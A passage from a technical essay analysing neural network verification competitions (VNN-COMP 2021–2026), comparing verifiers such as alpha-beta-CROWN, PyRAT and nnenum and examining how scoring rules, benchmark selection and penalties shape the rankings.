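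Vision transformers remain harder. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of 200 instances after removing those that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. I would treat this result with caution. Marabou's 200 proofs on the transformer benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound. The proposers note that their filtering removed most instances with counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. If ACT's proofs are correct, its method for these networks is much better than that of any leading tool, but its modest results elsewhere make that hard to believe.

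### What a time limit leaves undecided

On ReLU networks, the obstacle is time. Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark grew out of a large test of six image classifiers developed with certified training, also called provable training. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out.

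That is only 5%, but the timeouts alone would take a single machine about 35 days. They are also unevenly distributed. In the table below, "proved" is the share of test images that alpha-beta-CROWN proved robust. The last column adds the timeouts, giving the share that would be robust if all the undecided properties were true.

| Data and radius | Network | Correct | Proved | Timed out | Highest possible |
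|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

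The first two rows don't show whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust. The verifier proved clearly more properties for the standard network, but it timed out more than twice as often on the wide one, and if most of those unresolved properties are true, the wide network is more robust. A complete verifier could in principle settle the question, but it didn't do so within the limit of 1,000 seconds.

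Running a verifier for longer may not help much. If every open case splits in two and bounding a case always takes the same time, ten times as much time allows only about three more levels of splitting. Real searches do better when they can close many cases early, which they can't do on the hardest instances.

For the competition, Kaulen chose ten instances per network: four that alpha-beta-CROWN had solved within 100 seconds, three that it had solved in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. The 60 instances had a total time budget of six hours, an average of six minutes each. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 27 properties and found 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which used only a gradient attack on a CPU, also found 11 counterexamples but proved no properties.

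## What do rankings on different kinds of benchmark reveal about verifier design?

Overall rankings don't show how a verifier's performance varies between benchmarks, and many of these differences follow from a design choice, such as what the verifier splits or which layers it accepts. In 2021, nnenum, a CPU-based verifier, had the highest score on the collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu but finished eighth overall. It entered only three of the eight scored benchmarks, and on oval21, which has hard image instances, it proved two properties while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 12.

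The table gives benchmark scores from the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues. "Inputs" is the number of input values that matter for the property. A dash means the tool solved no instance or did not enter.

| Benchmark | Inputs | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 43.8 |
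| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 90.3 |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 74.4 | 85.6 | – | – |
| tinyimagenet | 9,408 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 61.8 | 76.4 | – | – |
| ml4acopf (power grid) | 22–402 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 58.8 | 70.6 | – | – |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 2–6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
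| lsnc_relu (stability certificates) | 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | – | – | – |

### Networks with few inputs

When a network has few inputs, most combinations of neuron signs can't occur. For example, in a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons, each neuron switches between its two linear pieces along a straight line in the input square. Twenty lines cut the square into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, where 190 is the number of pairs of lines that can cross. The 20 neurons have 2²⁰ sign combinations, over a million, so nearly all of them match no input.

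nnenum takes advantage of this. When its fast approximations fail, it splits a set of possible values only where a neuron's sign can change within it, and it spreads the resulting cases over many processor cores. In the 2022 report by Müller and colleagues, nnenum leads on ACAS Xu, on the Collins aircraft-maintenance benchmark, and on a benchmark of networks that estimate probability densities. Its lead came partly from bonuses for speed. On ACAS Xu it solved just one instance more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and on the density benchmark both solved 36.

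The alternative is to split the input box into smaller ones, and by 2026 that worked better on ACAS Xu. nnenum was fastest on an easy instance, taking 0.99 seconds to PyRAT's 2.06 and alpha-beta-CROWN's 2.37, but on another instance it took 61.5 seconds, while PyRAT took 1.83 and alpha-beta-CROWN 2.26. PyRAT's developers say it branches on the inputs for small networks. PyRAT and alpha-beta-CROWN both ran on a machine with a GPU, which can bound many boxes at once.

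Results from two weaker entrants show how much input splitting can make up for loose bounds. Agate, an unfinished verifier by David Shriver, splits inputs but gets very loose bounds from interval arithmetic, which tracks only a separate range for each neuron. SuperSimple uses the much tighter alpha-CROWN bounds but never splits. On ACAS Xu, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple 54. On safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 and SuperSimple 161. But Agate scored 0 on both benchmarks because a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

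A tool can now score well on some of these benchmarks without proving that any property holds. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs and runs an optimiser from the most promising ones. If the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox scored 100 on TLL Verify Bench and LinearizeNN. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks with five inputs, two penalties cancelled out its points.

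### Large image networks

Input splitting stops working on images because each split narrows the neurons' intervals very little. If a first-layer neuron weights all d inputs equally, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's interval by 1/(2d) of its width. That is 10% with five inputs, but about 0.016% with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph. Splitting on a neuron fixes its sign directly, however many inputs the network has.

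CORA shows the contrast most clearly. It splits inputs and neurons together and solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, yet none of the 400 on cifar100 and tinyimagenet, although its developers entered both. PyRAT handled both kinds of problem, but unevenly:

| Tool | Proofs on ACAS Xu | Proofs on cifar100 | Proofs on tinyimagenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 139 | 127 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 125 | 139 |
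| NeuralSAT | 139 | 104 | 100 |
| Bright | 133 | 89 | 104 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 88 | 75 |

PyRAT's zonotopes bound each ReLU between two parallel lines, which leaves slack that can build up over 17 or more convolutional layers. This is a likelier explanation for its results on large ReLU networks than a lack of neuron splits, because PyRAT does split neurons on those networks. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so PyRAT can split the input box into pieces small enough that the slack no longer matters. Bright, which uses GPU bound propagation with lower lines that need not be parallel to the upper ones, proved fewer properties than PyRAT on ACAS Xu but 29 more on tinyimagenet.

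The number of inputs seems to matter more to PyRAT than the size of the network. The cGAN networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. PyRAT proved eight properties of these networks, as many as alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, while NeuralSAT proved four. The number of inputs may also explain why nnenum did well on the huge VGGNet16 network in 2022. Some of that benchmark's properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so few inputs vary.

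These tables do not separate the effect of the GPU from that of neuron splits, because all five tools above use both. The 2021 results had suggested that branching mattered more, and an unscored benchmark of CIFAR-10 networks in the report by Bak and colleagues fits this. VeriNet, which branched on a CPU, proved 139 properties, compared with 107 for ERAN and 148 for alpha-beta-CROWN. More recently, Ladner and colleagues credited NNV, a Vanderbilt University tool that runs almost entirely on the CPU, with 93 proofs on cifar100. This may be a weak counterexample, because some of the 93 may not be proofs in the usual sense. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and its developers intend that method for larger networks.

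### Sigmoids and other curved functions

On networks with curved activation functions, it matters most that a verifier supports the network's operations. OVAL could not process the sigmoid half of the ERAN team's 2021 benchmark and proved 21 properties. Debona, a CPU tool from RWTH Aachen University that placed only sixth overall, proved 47, one more than ERAN. VeriNet, which has a relaxation designed for sigmoids, was fastest or tied for fastest on all 49 instances it solved. Alpha-beta-CROWN was slower on many of those instances but solved 12 more than VeriNet.

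Handling sigmoid functions no longer distinguishes the leading tools. The 2026 benchmark dist_shift connects a network that generates sheared digits to a digit classifier and uses both ReLU and sigmoid functions. Six tools, including CORA and N2v, solved all 72 instances.

The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf is harder. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62 properties, Vibecheck 60, NeuralSAT 45 and PyRAT 34. One part of each network predicts how to run the grid, using only ReLU functions and matrix products. The other calculates how far the prediction violates physical constraints, which requires sines, cosines and products. The proposers built this calculation into the network because the property format could not express trigonometric functions. The benchmark therefore tests how well a tool bounds a physical formula as much as how well it verifies the predictor. Alpha-beta-CROWN's good results here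 are consistent with its developers' long work on rules for many operations.

### Certificates for control systems

On the control benchmark lsnc_relu, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties each and no other tool proved any, even though the network has only 275 parameters. Control benchmarks have few inputs and small networks, so one would expect the results to resemble those on ACAS Xu.

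In this benchmark, a neural network controls a flying robot. A function V, called a Lyapunov function, measures how far the robot is from its target state. If V falls at every step, the robot settles at the target. In each instance, the verifier tries to prove that V falls from every state in a ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

A one-dimensional system shows why the ring makes verification harder. Let the state x halve at each step, take V(x) = |x|, and consider the ring 0.1 < |x| < 1. At each step V falls by |x| − |x/2| = |x|/2, which is more than 0.05 throughout the ring. But on any box that contains x = 0, the smallest decrease is 0, so a verifier that bounds only the decrease can keep splitting such boxes forever without finishing the proof. It must also bound V. On the box [−0.1, 0.1], V is at most 0.1, so the box contains no state in the ring and the verifier can discard it.

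In lsnc_relu, V is part of the network and there are six inputs. The verifier has to bound several quantities in each small box and show that at least one condition for a counterexample fails. PyRAT proved every true property on ACAS Xu but none here, which suggests that input splitting alone is not enough. It found eight of the 12 counterexamples, so it could run the network. NeuralSAT's developers entered it in every regular benchmark, but it solved no instance of this one.

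Alpha-beta-CROWN's Clip-and-Verify method suits the problem well because it discards the parts of a box where a linear bound rules out a counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it works with both input and neuron splits. The alpha-beta-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so it had good reason to develop such a method. Vibecheck solved all 80 instances too, but its developers do not say which of its techniques was responsible.

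The cersyve benchmark tests safety certificates, which are functions that mark a set of states as safe. The verifier must show that every state in the set obeys the safety constraints and that the controlled system never leaves the set. The input box covers the whole state space instead of a small neighbourhood of one point, so bounds computed without splitting are very loose. SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the six true properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances, and PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. Several verifier designs can therefore handle safety certificates, so lsnc_relu is probably unusual because of its ring conditions.

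### One network type or all of them

FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, verifies only two-level lattice (TLL) networks. Such a network computes

y = the maximum over several groups of (the minimum of the linear functions in the group).

A general verifier has to analyze thousands of ReLU neurons, but FastBATLLNN works directly with the network's linear functions. Suppose the property is y > c. With two inputs, each linear function equals c along a straight line, and these lines divide the input square into regions. Within a region, every function stays on one side of c, so the property holds either throughout the region or nowhere in it. The largest networks in the 2022 benchmark have up to 16,000 neurons when stored as ordinary ReLU networks, but they have only 64 linear functions and two inputs, which gives at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 regions. For a fixed number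 of inputs, FastBATLLNN's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

In 2022 FastBATLLNN entered only TLL Verify Bench, where it solved all 32 instances and scored the full 100 points. It was the fastest tool on every instance, although it ran on a machine with two virtual processors that was far cheaper than its rivals' machines. MN-BaB, alpha-beta-CROWN and VeriNet also solved all 32, and they scored lower (94.8, 91.9 and 83.3) only because FastBATLLNN earned more time bonuses. Specialisation made FastBATLLNN faster, even on cheap hardware, but didn't help it solve more instances than these three tools, and it finished ninth of 11 overall.

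The overall score favours tools that accept many kinds of network. Bak and colleagues noted in 2021 that the tools in all or nearly all benchmarks did best, and the top three in 2022 each entered every benchmark. Bright's results show how strong this effect is. In 2026 it supported only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU functions, and it competed on 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The totals below compare it with the tools in third and fourth place:

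| Tool | Place | Score on Bright's 11 benchmarks | Score on the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 3 | 995.4 | 818.2 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 948.0 | 777.5 |
| Bright | 7 | 1,000.5 | 0.0 |

On the benchmarks it entered, Bright scored slightly higher than PyRAT. It also beat NeuralSAT there, but only because penalties reduced NeuralSAT's safeNLP score to 0. PyRAT's lead of 813 points over Bright therefore comes entirely from benchmarks that Bright did not enter. Several of these contain functions that Bright did not support, such as sigmoids. However, accepting more networks does not guarantee a higher score. N2v, whose developers entered every benchmark, solved at least one instance on 20 of the regular ones but scored 984.5, less than Bright earned on 11.

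New kinds of property can also favour a different kind of bound. An extended-track benchmark named isomorphic_acasxu uses the format VNN-LIB 2.0, which lets one property refer to several networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the most properties on it, with 46, but PyRAT proved 40 and Vibecheck 34, even though Vibecheck finished well ahead of PyRAT overall. PyRAT's developers credit their zonotopes with handling relations between inputs and networks. The shared terms in a zonotope can cancel when a verifier compares two quantities that depend on the same input.

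### Do the leading verifiers complement one another?

A verifier with a low total may still solve instances that no other tool can. In a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) argues that competition rankings obscure this. König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images each. Five of the verifiers ran on CPUs (including nnenum, Marabou and VeriNet) and three on GPUs (alpha-beta-CROWN, MN-BaB and OVAL's BaDNB). The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year. König ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user might, and only on the network types it supported.

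Besides counting solved instances, König measures what each verifier adds to a group. A verifier's *marginal contribution* is the number of instances the group would lose without it. Suppose A and B solve the same 100 instances and C solves ten others. Removing either A or B alone loses nothing, so both have a marginal contribution of 0, while C has 10. This measure undervalues good verifiers that resemble each other. The *Shapley value* corrects for this by averaging a verifier's contribution over every order in which the group could form. For solved instances, this means splitting one point per instance equally among the verifiers that solve it, so A and B get 50 each and C gets 10.

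König concludes that the best verifiers strongly complement one another and that none consistently dominates. For example, on MNIST tanh networks, VeriNet, running on a CPU, solved 556 of the 600 instances, while the GPU tools alpha-beta-CROWN and MN-BaB together solved 319. On CIFAR-10 tanh networks, VeriNet solved none and the two GPU tools solved 497, nearly all by finding counterexamples.

Some of König's other totals are harder to interpret. On MNIST networks with only ReLU functions, the three GPU tools together solved 2,308 of 2,500 instances, but only 948 were solved by all three. One strong tool and two weak ones could produce the same gap even if the weak ones solved nothing that the strong one missed. Marginal contributions are therefore more informative than such totals.

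König finds the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN, a verifier from the University of California, each solved many instances that the other missed. The 2022 tables support this. On a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, nnenum proved 48 properties and PeregriNN 27, but on TLL Verify Bench, PeregriNN proved ten and nnenum one. But alpha-beta-CROWN proved more than either on both benchmarks, 66 on MNIST and 11 on TLL Verify Bench, so one tool can cover most of what two complementary tools can do.

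The 2026 results look much more like this last case. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 2,166 instances on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so no other tool can add anything there. It left 209 instances unsolved on the other 11, so adding all 12 rivals could solve at most another 6% of all instances. Excluding ACT's doubtful transformer proofs and SobolBox's unsound answers, the published totals show only one certain addition, a tinyimagenet counterexample that Vibecheck must have found and alpha-beta-CROWN missed. The true number may be higher, because tools with equal totals may have solved different instances.

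Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck also tied at 100 on 13 regular benchmarks, and many of these ties included other tools:

| Tools with a score of 100 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 9 | LinearizeNN |
| 7 | Collins |
| 6 | dist_shift |
| 5 | TLL Verify Bench |
| 4 | SAT ReLU |
| 3 | ACAS Xu, cersyve, MetaRoom |
| 2 | cGAN, cora, lsnc_relu, relusplitter, safeNLP |

Both leaders solved everything on ten of the 13 benchmarks, so neither has a marginal contribution there. These benchmarks no longer distinguish the two tools by what they can solve. One design may still be better than the other, since a tool that takes one second gets the same points as one that barely meets the time limit.

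The lower-ranked tools still complement each other. NeuralSAT did better than PyRAT on image networks and the power grid, while PyRAT did better on cGAN and on nn4sys, where many of the database networks have few inputs. Running both and keeping the better score on each benchmark would give a total of about 1,916, compared with 1,814 for PyRAT alone. The pair would still be over 360 points behind Vibecheck.

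### Design or settings?

König's use of default settings may partly explain why the verifiers complemented each other more in that study. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and many call an optimisation solver with dozens more. In the competition, developers see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them. OVAL could switch to input splits on networks with few inputs, and PyRAT's team can select a different mode and type of zonotope for each benchmark. A tool may contain a suitable method and still fail because its settings apply a different one.

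This makes it risky to attribute every low score to a design flaw. MN-BaB, for example, did much better on oval21 when its own team chose the settings than when its rivals tested it, although the instances also differed. NeuralSAT runs without tuning for individual benchmarks and still scored 100 on six of them in 2026, so its clause learning and bounds work well across quite different problems. On nn4sys, it produced 121 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN produced 194. The gap could be due to a weaker method or just the lack of tuning.

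Automated configuration is one way to separate the two. A program tries many combinations of settings on sample instances and keeps the one that performs best. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos applied this method to the competition's winner in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN*, presented at the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. Kaulen entered a much simpler tool, SuperSimple, partly because modern verifiers are complex to configure. The tool's description in Ladner and colleagues' report cites the paper on this point.

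Any improvement from such a search involves no new relaxation or branching rule. If every verifier received the same amount of automated tuning, on instances separate from the final ones, the remaining differences would better reflect design. Some of the differences above would certainly remain, because no setting would have let OVAL verify a sigmoid network in 2021 or let FastBATLLNN enter a second benchmark. PyRAT's deficit on tinyimagenet and NeuralSAT's on nn4sys are less certain to remain, because both tools could process the networks and solved many of the instances.

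## How far do scoring rules and benchmark choices explain the ranking?

A verifier's rank depends on what it can prove, but also on how the organisers turn answers into points and on which instances developers propose. ERAN and MN-BaB both competed while the rules rewarded speed. The organisers have since changed the rules several times:

| Edition | Rule or change |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The fastest tool on an instance gets 2 extra points and the second fastest gets 1. A wrong answer costs 100 points. |
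| 2022 | Tools must save every counterexample in a file. Easy counterexamples, worth 1 point in 2021, now earn 10 like the others. |
| 2023 | The speed bonus ends, and the penalty rises to 150 points. |
| 2024 | Participants vote on which benchmarks count in the main ranking. |
| 2026 | The organisers allow no numerical tolerance when they check a counterexample's input. |

### Speed and start-up time

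The speed bonus mattered most where several tools solved the same instances. On the collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu in 2021, four tools each solved 185 of the 186 instances, with 138 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Random sampling could find 28 of the counterexamples, so these earned only one point each. All four tools therefore received 138 × 10 + 19 × 10 + 28 = 1,598 points for their answers. The remaining points in Bak and colleagues' table came from speed:

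| Tool | Points for answers | Points for speed | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 1,598 | 312 | 100.0 |
| VeriNet | 1,598 | 254 | 97.0 |
| OVAL | 1,598 | 196 | 93.9 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,598 | 134 | 90.7 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN finished behind Marabou and Venus, although they had solved fewer instances. The organisers counted any time below one second as one second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so a tool that took 1.3 seconds could lose a point to one that took 1.0. In 2026, when there was no bonus, the three tools that solved all 186 instances tied at 100.

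ERAN's place in 2021 depended on how the organisers measured its start-up time. Loading a program and acquiring a GPU can take several seconds, so the organisers ran each tool on tiny networks and subtracted its shortest time from all its results. ERAN took 3.7 seconds to start with only the CPU, which it used on two benchmarks, and 7.1 seconds with the GPU. The organisers subtracted 3.7 seconds from every result, so ERAN's GPU times still included 3.4 seconds of start-up.

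Suppose ERAN finished an instance 7.6 seconds after launch. Subtracting 3.7 seconds leaves 3.9 seconds, which is too slow for a bonus if two rivals need only one second. Subtracting 7.1 seconds leaves 0.5 seconds, which counts as one second and ties for fastest.

With the single measurement, ERAN scored 581.1 and came fourth, 0.9 points behind OVAL. With separate measurements, it scored 643.4 and came third, 61.6 points ahead of OVAL. According to VNN-COMP's notes to the 2021 results, the organisers made this correction after presenting the results, in response to feedback from tool authors. VeriNet's score also rose, from 701.2 to 705.0, although its own times had not changed, probably because ERAN took speed points from the leading tool on some benchmarks and so lowered the maximum score there.

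### First place without the speed bonus

Alpha-beta-CROWN also ranks first by number of solved instances. The next table gives that number for the scored benchmarks and a score recalculated with 10 points per solved instance, no speed bonus and the same 100-point penalty.

| Year | Tool | Published score | Score without speed bonus | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 779.7 | 800 | 576 |
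| 2021 | VeriNet | 705.0 | 731 | 536 |
| 2021 | ERAN | 643.4 | 670 | 506 |
| 2021 | OVAL | 581.8 | 594 | 449 |
| 2022 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,274.9 | 1,282 | 950 |
| 2022 | MN-BaB | 1,017.5 | 1,048 | 812 |
| 2022 | VeriNet | 892.4 | 964 | 754 |

Removing the bonus doesn't change the order in either year. In 2021, alpha-beta-CROWN gets the maximum of 800, because after penalties no tool has a higher total on any benchmark. ERAN's third place no longer depends on start-up time. In 2022, alpha-beta-CROWN's lead over MN-BaB shrinks only from 257 points to 234.

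The simple count is also biased, because large benchmarks dominate it. A benchmark of small reinforcement-learning networks accounted for 296 of alpha-beta-CROWN's 950 answers in 2022, and MN-BaB and VeriNet also solved all 296. But alpha-beta-CROWN leads by both measures, so neither the bonus nor the weighting of benchmarks can explain its two wins.

### Who proposes the benchmarks?

Participants propose many of the benchmarks, so a team can choose networks that suit its own tool. In 2021, seven of the eight scored benchmarks came from competing teams:

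| Benchmark | Proposed by the team behind | That tool's rank on it | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar10_resnet | alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 100.0 |
| oval21 | OVAL | 1 | 100.0 |
| mnistfc | VeriNet | 2 | 92.7 |
| eran | ERAN | 3 | 70.1 |
| marabou-cifar10 | Marabou | 5 | 45.0 |
| nn4sys | NV.jl | 5 | 48.1 |
| verivital | NNV | last group | 0.0 |

Proposing a benchmark did not guarantee a good result on it, but it could affect the overall ranking. Without cifar10_resnet, which OVAL could not enter, OVAL would have beaten ERAN by 581.8 to 562.8.

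The same test shows how much alpha-beta-CROWN's lead owed to its own team's proposals:

| Edition | Benchmarks removed | Published lead | Lead without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | cifar10_resnet | 74.7 over VeriNet | 62.7 over VeriNet |
| 2022 | Large ResNets, NN4Sys | 257.4 over MN-BaB | 203.7 over MN-BaB |
| 2023 | NN4Sys, vision transformers | 336.8 over Marabou | 226.5 over PyRAT |
| 2026 | seven of 24 | 65.4 over Vibecheck | 67.6 over Vibecheck |

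Alpha-beta-CROWN still wins each time. In 2026, its own team's benchmarks helped Vibecheck slightly more than they helped alpha-beta-CROWN. But they hurt PyRAT, which trailed alpha-beta-CROWN by 530 points overall and by only 267 on the other 17 benchmarks.

A team can also influence results by choosing which instances to leave out. For the Large ResNets of 2022, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed every image on which an attack succeeded and every image that plain CROWN could verify. According to Müller and colleagues' figures, the second filter removed between 53% and 76% of the images that survived the attack, depending on the network.

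This removed instances on which the two tools would have tied, though it did not single out MN-BaB, since ETH's DeepPoly computes the same bounds as CROWN and could presumably have proved the same images. On the 98 instances that remained, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 69 and MN-BaB 63, so MN-BaB would score 91 without speed bonuses. If 70% of the instances had been easy for both tools to prove, and their success rates on the rest were unchanged, MN-BaB would have scored about 98.

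Such filters are useful because an instance that every tool solves doesn't help rank them. Other proposers also select hard instances. The OVAL team chose radii at which single-neuron relaxations fail, while the ETH team set the radii for its SRI ResNets using only an attack. Each choice favors different verifiers, and a benchmark score doesn't measure the share of ordinary problems that a tool would solve.

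A benchmark's proposer can also favour a rival's tool by using it to select instances. Kaulen, who entered SuperSimple in 2026, chose the instances of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark by how long alpha-beta-CROWN took to run on them. Because alpha-beta-CROWN had already solved 42 of the 60 instances, there were at most 18 on which another verifier could succeed where it had failed.

Since 2024, a benchmark has needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the regular track. This stops a team from adding its own benchmark to the main ranking without support. The rule could also lead teams to vote only for benchmarks they can handle, but the 2026 results suggest that they don't always. At least half of the participants had voted to include the traffic-sign benchmark, and only three of the 13 tools solved any of its instances.

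### Organisers who compete and teams that tune

Many of the people who run the competition or write its reports also develop verifiers. Three people wrote the 2021 report, and all of them had a tool in that year's competition. Stanley Bak entered nnenum, Taylor Johnson entered NNV and Changliu Liu entered NV.jl. Christopher Brix, first author of the 2023 report, was on that year's winning team. Developers of CORA, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple, NNV, n2v, nnenum and Vibecheck helped write the 2026 report, but nobody listed on the alpha-beta-CROWN team did.

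This is a conflict of interest, though a common one in a small research field. There is little evidence that it decided the results. The three tools entered by the 2021 organisers finished eighth, ninth and tenth. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the ranking, and the 2021 script has an option to turn ERAN's start-up correction on or off. In 2026 the organisers released the full evaluation platform, so teams can test their tools on their own servers under the same procedure.

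Tuning is harder to control. Teams must fix their settings for each benchmark before the final instances become public, but ACAS Xu uses the same 186 instances every year, so a new random seed doesn't stop teams from tuning to them.

NNV shows how the competition encourages tuning. Its developers state in Brix and colleagues' report that they used one approach for every benchmark in 2023. By 2026, they were tailoring it to each benchmark. The 2022, 2023 and 2026 reports all list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

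### How the organisers judge wrong answers

In 2021, tools did not have to supply counterexamples, so the organisers settled disagreements without that evidence. They considered a majority vote but based the reported benchmark scores on an "odd-one-out" rule, which treated a tool's answer as wrong if it was the only one to disagree with all the others. If two tools disagreed and no third had an answer, or if several tools gave each answer, the instance did not count. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the lone tool might sometimes have been right.

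This rule could easily miss a false proof. On oval21, NNV received credit for 16 proofs that nobody had checked independently, while neither OVAL nor alpha-beta-CROWN produced more than 12. NNV's score of −31 implies that the organisers judged two of its other answers wrong.

Mandatory counterexamples made the judgement much better from 2022, because the organisers could run the network on the saved input. The reports for four editions give these numbers of wrong answers:

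| Edition | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Marabou 26, Debona 14, NNV 12, NV.jl 5, Venus 1 |
| 2022 | CGDTest 41, VERAPAK 5, Marabou 1, alpha-beta-CROWN 1 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT 35, NNV 35, alpha-beta-CROWN 1 |
| 2026 | Agate 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, CORA 1, alpha-beta-CROWN 1 |

ERAN and MN-BaB have none. The counts include both false proofs and technical mistakes, such as the counterexample alpha-beta-CROWN failed to save in 2022 and the invalid ones Agate produced in 2026. A high count is a reason to examine a tool, but it is not enough to conclude that its proofs are unsound.

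The penalties do not always make guessing a bad strategy. Suppose a tool reports that every undecided property holds, and a share p of them is actually false. If rivals find all the counterexamples, the tool gains on average when

10(1 − p) > 150p,

which means p < 1/16. With the old 100-point penalty, the threshold was 1/11. Removing images on which attacks succeed makes p small, so a filter meant to make a benchmark harder can also make guessing profitable.

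In 2022, CGDTest searched for violations by gradient descent and had no method for proving a property, but it reported "holds" for all 98 instances of the Large ResNets benchmark. Rival tools found counterexamples for only three of them, so the scoring rules credited CGDTest with 95 proofs and penalized it for three wrong answers. It scored 89.2 on that benchmark, ahead of MN-BaB's 82.9, and finished fifth overall.

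The higher penalty has not removed the problem. In the 2026 regular track, no tool found a counterexample on NN4Sys, VGGNet16, the vision transformers or the object-detection benchmark yolo, so a program that answered "holds" to every instance would have scored 100 on each. It would also have scored 73 on LinearizeNN, where only one of 60 properties is false, and perhaps a few points on a benchmark of indoor images. Its total of about 475 would have beaten two entrants, SobolBox and Agate, but fallen far short of the leaders, because penalties would have reduced nearly all its other scores to zero.

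The effect of one wrong answer also depends on the benchmark's size, because the organisers divide each tool's points by the best tool's. On the 100-instance SAT ReLU benchmark, the 150-point penalty for a wrong answer lowered CORA's overall score by 15 points. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, the same penalty lowers the overall score by 1.4 points. A benchmark score can't fall below zero, so wrong answers have no further effect once a tool reaches it. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones on safeNLP, but 65 wrong answers would have been enough to reduce its score to zero.

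Without those penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third in 2026, ahead of PyRAT. It would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 1,814.7 overall, about one point more than PyRAT's total.

### When a counterexample is almost valid

Even when a counterexample has been saved, the organisers have to decide how closely it must satisfy the constraints. In the earlier two-neuron example, both inputs lie in [−1, 1] and h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, so the property h₁ + h₂ < 2.000001 holds. But if the organisers allow inputs to fall outside that range by one millionth, x₁ = 1.000001 and x₂ = 0 give h₁ + h₂ = 2.000001, which violates the property, and a tool that correctly proved it could lose points.

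Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter check of counterexamples for 2026. The input must satisfy the original constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and rivals that reported a proof receive a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but those rivals keep their points.

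The property h₁ + h₂ < 2.00005 also holds, but the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives 2, only 0.00005 short of a violation. One tool can therefore earn 10 points for proving the property, and another tool can earn 10 for claiming to violate it.

Something like this seems to have happened on a new benchmark for adaptive cruise control. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. At least one of each tool's counterexamples must therefore contradict an alpha-beta-CROWN proof, yet none of the three tools was penalized. The rule avoids punishing tiny numerical differences, and so it sometimes rewards two contradictory answers.

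### Attacks on verifiers' arithmetic

Rounding can also make a proof false in ways that are much larger than a tolerance. Suppose part of a network computes

(16,777,216 + h) − 16,777,216

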